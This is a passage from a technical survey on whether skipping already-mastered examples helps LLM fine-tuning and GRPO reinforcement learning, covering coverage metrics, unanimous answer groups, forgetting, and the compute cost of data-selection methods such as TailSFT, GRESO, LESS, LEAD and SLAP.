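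$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \ge N\right]$$

Here π\* is the ideal model, and a lower value means better coverage. Their theorem applies to rules that stop training on a response once its probability reaches β times its starting value. With the best β, such a rule gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT or the best fixed threshold, for any base model, set of correct answers and training sample. This rule can be strictly better, and a fixed threshold can be worse than standard SFT.

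The theorem has limited practical use. It assumes idealized training on a single prompt, and it stops training on each response once its probability reaches a multiple of its starting value, while the algorithm drops a set share of every batch. Good coverage can also be trivial to achieve. The base model in the example gives each correct answer half the probability it should have, so it has perfect coverage for any N above 2 without any training, even though half of its answers are wrong.

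#### The graph task

The graph task separates pass@1 from coverage under controlled conditions. Each graph has a start, a finish and eight layers of four points between them. In three layers, two points lead onward, and in the other five only one does, which gives 2³ = 8 valid paths. A small transformer first learns from randomly chosen valid paths. Fine-tuning then rewards one path per graph, chosen by one of two opposite rules. Which rule applies depends on a property of the whole graph that is hard to learn.

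Suppose three-quarters of the graphs follow the first rule and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. If it always uses the first rule, it gets 75% right with either one attempt or eight. If it picks a rule at random for each attempt, it gets 50% right with one attempt and 99.6% with eight. Malladi and colleagues' results, mentioned earlier, show the same kind of trade-off between standard SFT and all three filters they tried: a fixed threshold, a lowest-loss share and TailSFT. Standard SFT also had the lowest loss, so comparing losses would not have revealed its worse pass@8.

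TailSFT did slightly worse than the two simpler filters. This is unsurprising, because an ideal base model would give every valid path a probability of 1/8, so every graph would have the same starting loss. The results are therefore good evidence for skipping well-fitted examples, but they don't show whether it helps to compare each example's current loss with its starting loss. Malladi and colleagues' experiments on language models don't show this either, because they compare TailSFT only with standard SFT.

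#### Results on OLMo-3 7B

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of OLMo-3 7B for two epochs on mathematics and for three to five epochs on three programming datasets. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and test. The largest gains were 16.8 points in programming and 3.1 in mathematics. Changes in pass@1 were mixed, with drops of up to 2.8 points.

Some of TailSFT's gain over standard SFT comes from damaging the model less. On AIME competition problems, the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 20.9% before fine-tuning to 15.2% with standard SFT, but only to 18.3% with TailSFT.

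The largest gains are hard to attribute to TailSFT alone because the learning rates also differed. In the ten comparisons that use the BigCode and Magicoder datasets, the standard runs had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the TailSFT runs had 2 × 10⁻⁵. TailSFT improved pass@16 in all ten. In the other eight comparisons, where the learning rates were equal, TailSFT improved pass@16 in five, by 1.2 to 4.3 points, and lowered it in three, by 0.2 to 2.7 points.

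The 16.8-point gain is one of the unequal comparisons. It comes from CruxEval-O, a test of predicting what a program will output. At the lower learning rate, dropping just one example in eight already gave a gain of 15.5 points, and Malladi and colleagues report no standard run at that rate on this test. The lower rate may account for much of the improvement. They do report standard runs at several rates for MBPP+ programming problems after training on Magicoder:

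| Training | Learning rate | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% | 75.9% |
| Standard | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.4% | 75.3% |
| Standard | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.0% | 75.1% |
| TailSFT, dropping 25% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54.6% | 78.7% |
| TailSFT, dropping 50% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.9% | 79.7% |
| Standard | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.1% | 80.7% |
| TailSFT, dropping 25% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.5% | 80.4% |

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the filter clearly improves coverage with little loss in pass@1. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, standard SFT has the best coverage of all, and the filter only lowers pass@1. A developer who wants more coverage should probably try a lower learning rate before adding a filter.

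Better coverage should matter most when reinforcement learning comes next, since the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its sampled answers are wrong. Malladi and colleagues continued training four pairs of models with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the mathematics pair on two benchmarks and each of the three programming pairs on one. The models that started from TailSFT finished with higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the mathematics pair and one programming pair, both models were fine-tuned at the same learning rate. In those pairs, the TailSFT model finished ahead by 1.2 and 2.6 points on the mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 on the programming benchmark, where it had been 2.4 points behind before reinforcement learning. These results are the best evidence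 that the filter preserves something useful.

Malladi and colleagues also suggest a way to predict where TailSFT will help. On problems that the base model sometimes solves in 16 attempts, they estimate how much coverage standard SFT loses and divide that by how much it gains. TailSFT improved coverage on those problems in ten of the 11 combinations where this ratio was above 1, and left it unchanged in the other. Computing the ratio requires a complete standard run, so it is more useful for explaining results than for saving work.

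#### Does the filter save compute?

Malladi and colleagues' implementation of TailSFT saves no compute. Recording the starting losses takes a forward pass over the whole dataset, which uses about a third of the compute of one training epoch. During training, the software still runs every example through the model, then sets the dropped losses to zero.

An implementation could skip the backward pass for dropped examples. The backward pass makes up two-thirds of the compute, so dropping 25% of examples would save about 17% of each epoch's compute, or two-thirds of an epoch over four epochs. Computing the starting losses would use up half of that saving, leaving one-third of an epoch, or 8% of the run's compute. The run still might not finish sooner. In the programming experiments, each of eight processors held one example at a time, so a processor with a dropped example would wait for the others.

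### RAISE

*RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces these fixed rules with a small network that learns which instructions to use at each step of fine-tuning. Its inputs are the model's current validation performance, the stage of the run, a summary of the instruction's meaning, its length and difficulty, and how often the model has trained on it. Reinforcement learning rewards the network when validation loss falls after an update. At each step, the method picks the instructions that the network scores highest from every cluster of similar ones.

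With RAISE, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 55.5 on three multiple-choice tests after 1% of the updates of a full run on a cleaned version of Alpaca, compared with 54.3 using the full dataset and 54.2 using a random 1%. On Tülu 3, which has better data, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.7 with RAISE using 1% of the data, below the 61.5 it averaged with the full dataset, but reached 62.8 with 5%.

The 1% leaves out the compute used to train the selector, which requires up to 30 short fine-tuning runs. Lv and colleagues put the total at about 1.9 times the compute needed to train on the full dataset. The selector also learns from validation questions drawn from the same benchmarks as the tests, an advantage that random selection and full training don't have.

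The useful instructions changed over time. RAISE selected widely varied ones in the first two-thirds of the run and a much narrower group at the end, and removing information about the current training stage hurt performance more than removing any other input. But RAISE doesn't detect mastery of individual examples, because it measures difficulty only once, with a separate model, and doesn't use the current model's loss on the instruction it is scoring.

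### Waiting until the model starts to forget

If a model can forget what it has mastered, a developer might do better to postpone an example than to drop it. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, studied this idea in pretraining, with a model of 100 million parameters. They define how much the model retains of text i after training on τ further tokens as

$$\Delta_i(\tau) = \ell_i(\text{when first seen}) - \ell_i(\tau \text{ tokens later})$$

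The difference is large while the model remembers the text and shrinks as it forgets. Tracking it for every text would take too much compute, so the researchers compared the loss on earlier training text with the loss on unseen text at single checkpoints. Most of the earlier text's advantage disappeared after the model trained on another 1 to 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same at checkpoints from 20 to 500 billion tokens into the run.

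Researchers have proposed repeating data in a fixed order, so that each text returns just as the model begins to forget it. To test the effect of spacing, they repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and mixed in different amounts of web text. Accuracy on competition problems peaked after about 30 epochs with 0.05 billion tokens of web text per epoch, about 125 epochs with 0.15 billion, and about 175 epochs with 0.8 billion.

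Spacing can't explain all of this, because adding just 0.05 billion tokens of web text gave far better results than training on mathematics alone, although it barely changed the interval between repeats. Zuo and colleagues attribute that improvement to variety, which also increased in the other mixtures. Their method doesn't yet respond to individual examples, and they leave a scheduler that would do so to future work.

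Fine-tuning datasets are usually much smaller than these intervals. A dataset of 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each has 50 million tokens, so each example would repeat 20 to 100 times sooner than this model took to mostly forget a text. If fine-tuned models forgot as slowly, a developer could skip a mastered example for many epochs before it needed another pass. But Zuo and colleagues suspect that larger models forget more slowly and that higher learning rates speed up forgetting, so the interval for a fine-tuned model could be quite different.

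## What happens to mastered prompts in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning often follows SFT, and it needs no reference responses for tasks that software can check. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average answers more likely. If the model has mastered the prompt, all its answers are correct and none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on mastered prompts therefore stops automatically, but the model still has to generate a full group of answers first.

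### The group-relative advantage

GRPO, the method that Malladi and colleagues used after TailSFT, gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the score of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size. With eight answers, the advantages are:

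| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers are correct, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and the software sets the advantages to zero. The same happens when all eight are wrong. A group is unanimous if all its answers get the same score.

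If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Eight answers are unanimous less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, 43% of the time at 0.9 and 92% of the time at 0.99. Larger groups lower these rates only slowly. At 0.99, 32 answers are still unanimous 72% of the time and take four times the compute.

Prompts that the model solves about half the time have the most influence on an update because their scores vary the most. Koyluoglu (2026) proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that the sum of absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. If each answer scores 0 or 1 and the model's success rate is p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99.

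The weights can still move somewhat when a group is unanimous. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested 190 problems on which a small model's 512 answers had been all correct or all incorrect, and found that this penalty dominated the updates. Adam's stored gradients can also move the weights, as described earlier.

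By the earlier estimates, generating eight answers takes more than twice the compute of an SFT step on one response of the same length. A mastered prompt therefore wastes more compute in reinforcement learning than in SFT, even if the software skips the backward pass.

### How common are unanimous groups?

Before training, Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 maths problems eight times each. The model solved 17.1% of the problems every time and never solved 34.3% of them. About half of the problems therefore produced eight right answers or eight wrong ones, but two-thirds of these were too hard for the model rather than mastered.

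As the model improves, fewer prompts produce mixed groups. In *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the share of such prompts fell to around 20% late in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Partial credit makes it rare for every response in a group to get the same score. Koyluoglu found that this happened in only 1.1% of groups on a financial research task where a language model graded reports against a list of criteria. But the scores varied by similar amounts on most questions, so the variation was little help in choosing which questions to train on.

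### Discarding unanimous groups

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed dynamic sampling, which drops unanimous groups and generates answers to other prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. This takes twice as many answers if half of the groups are unanimous, and five times as many if 80% are.

In DAPO, dynamic sampling was the last of five changes added to GRPO. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The paper also reports that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time, because the model needed fewer updates and a few very long answers largely determined how long generation took.

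Other developers found dynamic sampling less worthwhile. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained models to assess image quality, only 15.75% of GRPO's groups were unanimous. Dynamic sampling improved the results slightly but required 87% more answers and about 40% more time per epoch, so the developers went back to GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps. It attributes this to the method removing a prompt's correct answers and keeping the wrong ones. *DAPO* drops whole groups, so the paper may not have tested the same method.

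Moving on to other prompts at least takes less compute than continuing to sample a mastered one. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, for a prompt with success rate p, getting both a right and a wrong answer takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average. That is three attempts when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.99.

### Predicting which prompts to skip

GRESO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids generating many of these answers by using each prompt's history. If a prompt's last z groups were all unanimous, GRESO skips it with probability

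$$1 - q^{z}$$

With q = 0.5, the chance of skipping a prompt is 50% after one unanimous group, 75% after two in a row and 88% after three. A mixed group resets the count, z, to zero. GRESO keeps separate values of q for prompts that are too easy and too hard, and adjusts both values during the run to keep each kind of prompt near a target share.

More than 90% of the prompts that gave unanimous groups in one epoch had done so before. But about 20% of previously unanimous prompts later gave mixed groups, which is why GRESO never excludes a prompt permanently. The model's success rate on some of these prompts may not have changed, since a steady rate of 0.9 will produce both unanimous and mixed groups by chance.

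With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO used 6.3 million answers, while dynamic sampling used 13.1 million. GRESO cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 178 hours to 88, and its average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling.

These savings are relative to dynamic sampling, which generates far more answers than plain GRPO. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same number of updates. GRESO generated 1.58 times as many answers as GRPO, and dynamic sampling 2.45 times as many. Average accuracy was 31.1% with GRPO, 32.4% with GRESO and 32.9% with dynamic sampling. When the methods generated about the same number of answers, GRPO beat the other two, which made fewer than half as many updates.

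A prompt's history is also unavailable in the first epoch. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) use a smaller model's answers instead. Combining this method with dynamic sampling reduced the number of answers by 10.6% at the same accuracy. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) trains a small model to predict difficulty, and matched dynamic sampling while using only 31% to 34% as many answers.

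Koyluoglu instead pools the history of similar prompts. The method sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, and estimates how much the scores in each bin currently vary within a group. To choose each prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's range of uncertainty and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest value. Its estimates for bins it has not used recently become more uncertain, so it eventually tries those bins again.

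This table compares methods on Qwen3-1.7B after 250 steps, with a separately tuned learning rate for each. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Choice of prompts | Unanimous groups used in training | Answers generated per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 64 | 40.24% |
| Random, without prompts solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 before training | 18% | 64 | 41.22% |
| Fixed weights that favor harder bins | 19% | 64 | 41.57% |
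| Koyluoglu's method | 11% | 64 | 42.25% |
| Dynamic sampling | 0% | 137 | 42.51% |

Dynamic sampling needed 2.1 times as many answers as Koyluoglu's method to reach about the same accuracy. But these counts leave out the 303,760 answers used to sort the prompts, while the run itself used only 16,000. With sorting included, dynamic sampling would need far fewer answers for a single run. The gain over random prompts is also fragile, and fell from 2.0 points to 0.5 when Koyluoglu doubled the LoRA rank.

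Removing unanimous groups may not be what makes these models better. Koyluoglu tried ten combinations of batch size and group size and found no correlation between the share of unanimous groups removed and the gain in accuracy, though ten points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* found that the share of training batches with ineffective gradients strongly predicted stagnation and poor final performance across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible. A model that has little left to learn from its prompts will stagnate and produce many unanimous groups, but replacing those groups with mixed ones won't necessarily help.

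### Learning from unanimous groups

Some methods try to get a training signal out of the answers already generated. Le and colleagues designed RL-ZVP to reward every answer in an all-correct group and penalize every answer in an all-wrong one. The size depends on the entropy H of the model's predictions at each token, which is high where the model is choosing among several plausible continuations:

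$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all answers are correct} \\ -\alpha\,(H_{\max} - H_t) & \text{if all answers are wrong} \end{cases}$$

H_max is the highest entropy in the answer, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. In a mastered answer, routine tokens with low entropy get almost no reward, so RL-ZVP does little to make the model more certain of them.

Compared with GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 31.1% to 33.9% with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and from 49.9% to 55.1% with Qwen3-8B-Base. The largest gain on any test was 8.61 points. The larger model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so failures rather than mastered prompts provided much of its early signal.

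An experiment on the smaller model separates the two. Average accuracy on three tests was 49.9% with the full method, 47.3% without the signal from all-correct groups, and 46.8% with GRPO. This suggests mastered prompts were useful, but almost all of that 2.6-point difference between the first two comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The method is also sensitive to α, doing no better than GRPO at 0.05 and worse at 0.30.

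Later tests found smaller gains. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a different training setup and measured improvements of 0.1 to 0.3 points. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 1.6 points on tests of reasoning about images.

Another approach encourages more varied answers so that fewer groups are unanimous. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature for prompts that no longer give a signal. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale, reports that wider exploration cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17%. It used RL-ZVP on the roughly 5% that remained.

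### The missing pull towards old answers

In SFT, even a mastered example pushes the model slightly towards its one reference response on every pass. With GRPO, a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time usually has no effect, but in about 8% of groups of eight, at least one answer is wrong. Usually it is exactly one, which gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven correct answers get 0.38 each. The correction is rare but strong, and it favors whatever correct answers the model wrote.

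GRPO therefore avoids one kind of damage from SFT, because it doesn't keep pushing the model's answers to mastered prompts towards a single wording. But it also does nothing to preserve those answers when updates for other prompts change the same weights.

Qin, Yang and colleagues checked for this kind of forgetting by returning to prompts that the model had solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the new group of answers contained both right and wrong ones. This alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model with a constant success rate of 0.97 would produce a mixed group of eight 22% of the time. In a more convincing controlled comparison, they started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the model with immediate review.

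The ReMind method puts mastered prompts in a queue and uses them to replace a tenth of the batch at every fifth step, or about 2% of all training prompts. A prompt leaves the queue if the model again solves it every time, and otherwise goes to the back. On eight tests of reasoning about images, ReMind raised average accuracy from 60.3% with GRPO to 64.1%. The gain is surprisingly large, since only about a fifth of the reviewed prompts gave any training signal. Reviewing more than 2% brought no further improvement.

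Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied the same problem with SFT. They saved the answers that GRPO had reinforced and trained new models on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. It also lowered pass@64 in five of them, from 59.4% to 51.9% for Qwen2.5-3B on maths. In the original order, answers to a prompt disappear from the data once the model has mastered it, but the remaining answers also change over time.

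Mixing earlier correct answers back in reduced forgetting and raised pass@64 in all six cases, though pass@1 rose in only three. Shen and colleagues then added the same kind of SFT loss on past correct answers to reinforcement learning, which also reduced forgetting and substantially improved coverage, with similar or higher pass@1. Training on mastered material therefore doesn't always damage coverage and can help preserve it. One likely reason these results differ from ordinary SFT is that the stored answers are the model's own and can include several for the same prompt.

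## Does skipping mastered examples save compute once the search for them is paid for?

Finding mastered examples takes compute, either for forward passes over the dataset or for sampling answers. Skipping mastered examples saves compute only if finding them takes less compute than training on them would.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer scores every example with one forward pass, then trains for E epochs on a fraction f of the dataset. A forward pass takes a third of the operations of a training step. If one epoch on the full dataset costs 1, scoring costs 1/3 and training costs fE. Together they are cheaper than training on everything if

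$$\frac{1}{3} + fE < E, \quad \text{or} \quad f < 1 - \frac{1}{3E}$$

With S sampled answers per example, each about as long as the example, the condition becomes

$$f < 1 - \frac{S}{3E}$$

The table gives the largest share of the dataset a developer can keep and still break even.

| Search | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Four sampled answers | never | 56% | 83% |
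| Eight sampled answers | never | 11% | 67% |

Sampling four answers per example takes more compute than a whole epoch of training, so in a one-epoch run it could not save compute overall even if the developer then dropped every example. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training but not for scoring, which changes the 3 in both formulas to a 2. The limits for one forward pass then fall to 50% for one epoch and 83% for three.

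A filter that removes only mastered examples would struggle to meet these limits. If one forward pass could find the 15.5% of instructions that GPT-4 labeled easy in IterSelectTune's first round, finding and skipping them would increase the total compute for a one-epoch run by 18% and reduce it for a three-epoch run by 4%.

The formulas assume that the same model does the scoring and the training, that the number of epochs stays the same, and that the kept examples are of average length. Selection methods often keep longer-than-average examples. If the kept 20% are twice as long as average, training on them takes 40% of the original training compute.

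Counting operations also understates how long sampling takes. A model generates one token at a time and reads its weights from memory at each step, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Answering many prompts at once helps, but generation usually still performs fewer operations per second than training on the same hardware. If it performed a third as many, sampling four answers per example would take longer than three epochs of training.

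Using less compute than full training is also not enough to justify selection. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* gives a more general version of the first inequality and notes that a random subset satisfies it too. A random subset needs no scoring, so the developer can use that compute to train on more examples. In a one-epoch run, scoring every example and keeping 20% takes as much compute as training on a random 53%. With three epochs, it takes as much as training on a random 31%. The selected 20% has to produce a better model than the random subset that uses the same compute.

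### Which selectors repay their cost?

Yin and Rush (2024) ran the most thorough test of this in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. They trained more than 600 models, mainly Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. They compared random selection with four methods meant to find examples useful for a particular test. BM25 counts words shared with sample questions, an embedding method compares vectors from a small model, and a third method uses perplexity. LESS, which needs the most compute, selects examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the sample questions.

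A 7B model did the scoring for perplexity and LESS, whatever the size of the model to be trained. Their estimates imply these search costs, as a share of one epoch of training on the whole pool:

| Selector | Operations | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
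| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 98% | 17% |

LESS gave the best models when Yin and Rush counted only training compute. When they also counted the compute used for the search, BM25 and the embedding method were the better choice for the 7B and 13B models. Perplexity and LESS became worthwhile only for the 70B model, and only when it trained on more than about 5% of the data. From curves fitted to the 7B and 13B results, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scoring model, and LESS when about 10 times as large. The 70B runs support the ratio for LESS. The ratio for perplexity is less certain because they trained no model near 35 billion parameters.

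All of these runs lasted one epoch, which is the worst case for a search that takes a lot of compute. Over three epochs, LESS would use 61% as much compute as full training for a 7B model, instead of 184%. The selection methods also score examples more on relevance to a test than on whether the model has already mastered them, so the results are better evidence about how much compute scoring takes than about the value of skipping mastered examples.

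Ivison and colleagues trained for two epochs and selected from a much larger pool of 5.8 million examples. At equal total compute, their method RDS+ beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. By their formula, scoring the pool took about six times as many operations as training on those 326,000. Scoring and training together still took 39% of the compute needed to train on the whole pool.

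The compute budget may also affect which examples are worth selecting. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on a mixture of 1,000 high-quality examples and 9,000 ordinary ones. Its budget-aware selection method gave lower perplexity than other methods at every budget tested. The experiment was small and used an old model, but the idea is sensible. A developer with little compute may want only the best examples, but with more compute, training on those alone would soon mean repeating them.

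### Scoring with a smaller model

If the scoring model is one-fifth the size of the trained model, a forward pass over the data uses a fifteenth of the compute of a training epoch. In a one-epoch run, the developer then recovers the compute spent on scoring by dropping 7% of the data, instead of the 33% required when the two models are the same size.

Small models can be good enough for scoring examples, as the results with GPT-2's IFD scores suggested. Ivison and colleagues tried several scoring models for RDS+ and averaged the results over eight trained models. The average was 63.0 with Llama 2 7B, 61.9 with the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, and 62.4 with Llama 2 70B.

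Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, build the small model by compressing the weight matrices of the model they plan to train, then training the compressed model to produce similar gradients. With Llama-3.2-3B, they used gradients to select 5% of Dolly's 15,000 examples. Scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the ready-made 1B model, and 43 to 51 with compressed models, including the time to build them. After training on the selected data, the 3B model averaged 49.1 on three tests when the full model was used for scoring, 47.4 when the 1B model was used, and 47.5 to 49.0 when compressed models were used.

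This scoring was probably not worth the compute. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports scores for Llama-3.2-3B on the same three tests before any fine-tuning, and they average 48.9. The two papers may have run the tests differently, but training on the selected data seems to have improved the model very little. Scoring also required a gradient for each of the 15,000 examples, while training for four epochs on 750 examples took only 3,000 example passes.

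A trained classifier can use even less compute. IterSelectTune's BERT has under 2% as many parameters as the 7B model it selects data for. But a classifier has to learn which examples to select, and BERT may not have done so. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the gradient-based scores directly, but the examples it selected gave an average score of only 45.7.

Small models find fewer of the mastered examples because they have mastered less themselves. A 1B model would miss many examples that an 8B model from the same family can already handle. But most of the examples it did find would probably be safe to drop, so its mistakes would mostly be keeping examples that could have been skipped.

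### Using the same scores several times

If a developer uses one set of scores for R runs, each run accounts for 1/R of the search compute, and the limit for one forward pass rises to 1 − 1/(3ER). A developer who tries five learning rates with one epoch each can keep up to 93% of the data without using more compute than training on all of it. Reusing mastery scores works well here because all five runs start from the same model. Scores are harder to reuse for a new base model, which will have mastered different examples.

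Yin and Rush tested reuse across tasks by sharing LESS's gradient calculations among several models, each trained from the same pool for a different task. For a 7B model tested on MMLU, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives with 10 tasks and beat them with 20. For a 13B model, it matched them with 5 tasks and beat them with 10.

*Let the Target Select for Itself* instead presents a method that does most of its computation once per target task, so a new pool of data needs only two forward passes per example. With four pools and three target tasks, it used 69% less compute for selection than LESS. LESS would be more efficient with one pool and many tasks.

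### LEAD

Lin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, reuse the losses from training, as InfoBatch does, to choose 15,000 examples from a pool of about 600,000:

1. Before training, compute every example's IFD and sort the pool into seven levels of difficulty. Within each level, group the examples by type of task.
2. In each round, pick the level of difficulty that has been most useful so far, while sometimes trying others.
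3. Train on the examples in that level with the highest utility, taking some from each type of task.
4. Update the utilities, and credit the level with how far they fell.

The utility u of example x in round t is

$$u_t(x) = (1-b)\,\big[\ell_{t-1}(x) + \Delta_t\big] + b\,u_{t-1}(x)$$

Here ℓ is the loss from the forward pass, computed just before the weights change. Δ is an estimate of how much the update changes the loss, based on gradients from earlier rounds. The last term smooths out random variation, and b = 0.1 worked best. If an example has a loss of 0.90, an estimated change of −0.10 and a previous utility of 1.20, its new utility is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.84.

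LEAD tends to skip mastered examples because their losses are low. But training computes a new loss only for the examples just used, so the utilities of all the others are based on older information. Examples with wrong reference answers also keep a high utility, as they do with any method that favors high losses.

The table shows average scores on four tests of general knowledge, multilingual question answering, maths and programming:

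| Model | All 600,000 | Random 15,000 | LEAD's 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.3 | 57.6 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.5 | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3 | 66.5 | 72.6 |

These are large gains, but between half and three-quarters of LEAD's advantage over the full dataset comes from the multilingual test. Updating the scores during training adds only a small part of the gain. With plain loss as the utility, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.2 when Lin and colleagues selected the data once and 64.3 when they reselected it every round.

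Lin and colleagues describe LEAD as needing no extra inference, but that is true only after its first step, an initial pass over the pool. They report 10.3 hours for this pass, compared with 98.0 hours for selecting by IFD. The gap is puzzling because LEAD's first step also computes IFD. The reported times are averages per round, so the 10.3 hours may be a longer pass averaged over several rounds.

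Even a single forward pass over the pool would account for most of LEAD's compute. Because Lin and colleagues trained with LoRA, the pass takes as many operations as training on 300,000 examples once, while four epochs on LEAD's 15,000 examples amount to 60,000 example passes. The total is still 15% of the compute for four epochs on the full pool. But the same compute would cover four epochs on 90,000 random examples, and Lin and colleagues compare LEAD with training on only 15,000 random examples.

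### SLAP

*SLAP* (Zou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate search by scoring each batch as it comes up. It runs a forward pass on the whole batch and divides the examples into bands by loss. It then favors examples with a high loss and, within each band, picks the ones whose last-layer gradients differ most. An example's chance of selection is proportional to the exponential of its loss, so an example with a loss of 2.60 gets about 13 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.05.

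Every example goes through the forward pass, but only the selected ones go through the backward pass, which is two-thirds of the work. Dropping a share p of each batch therefore saves at most 2p/3 of the computation. Zou and colleagues claim 20–40% less training data and 20–40% less computation, but dropping 20–40% of the examples would save at most 13–27% of the computation.

Most of their experiments use a "pruning rate" of 70%. This would save up to 47% of compute if 70% is the share dropped, as in their compute formula, but only 20% if it is the share kept, as in their algorithm. The formula also leaves out the compute for comparing gradients, and the savings are calculated from operation counts, not measured in running time.

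The claim that SLAP matches full training depends on validation loss. Zou and colleagues defend this measure with ten experiments on more than 200,000 users of a chat service, in which models with lower loss had longer conversations. That is more support than most studies offer, but longer conversations don't necessarily mean better answers. The runs lasted only one epoch, so they ended before the stage where validation loss and answer quality often diverge.

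Zou and colleagues also measured how closely the models' answers overlapped with reference answers, but they compared SLAP only with other ways of dropping data. On Chinese chat data, SLAP scored 27.1 on BLEU-4 and random selection scored 22.1. On translation and fiction dialogues, SLAP led by less than a point. If SLAP does train on 30% of the data, training on a random 53% would take the same compute and be a fairer comparison.

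### Operations, time and money

A method that saves operations may not finish sooner. Scoring examples before training delays the start of the run, though the work is easy to split among processors because each example can be scored separately. Skipping examples inside a batch can leave processors idle, as in TailSFT's experiments. Yin and Rush give LESS's running time as 54 hours on a single A100 processor, including 48 hours to compute gradients. Eight processors could cut that step to about six hours, but the total processor time would be the same.

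Comparisons by time can also leave out some of the time and money spent on selection. *T-SHIRT* selects data from the GPT-4 version of Alpaca in 40 minutes. Its comparison with another selector, DEITA, omits the time DEITA needs to collect ratings from a commercial model. Even if that time were included, the fees for the ratings would not be. Such fees can be about a hundred times the cost of local processing, by SelectIT's estimates. *MADS* (2026) avoids them by scoring examples with a 3B model. If the trained model has 8 billion parameters, each forward pass of the 3B model over the data takes an eighth of the compute of a training epoch.

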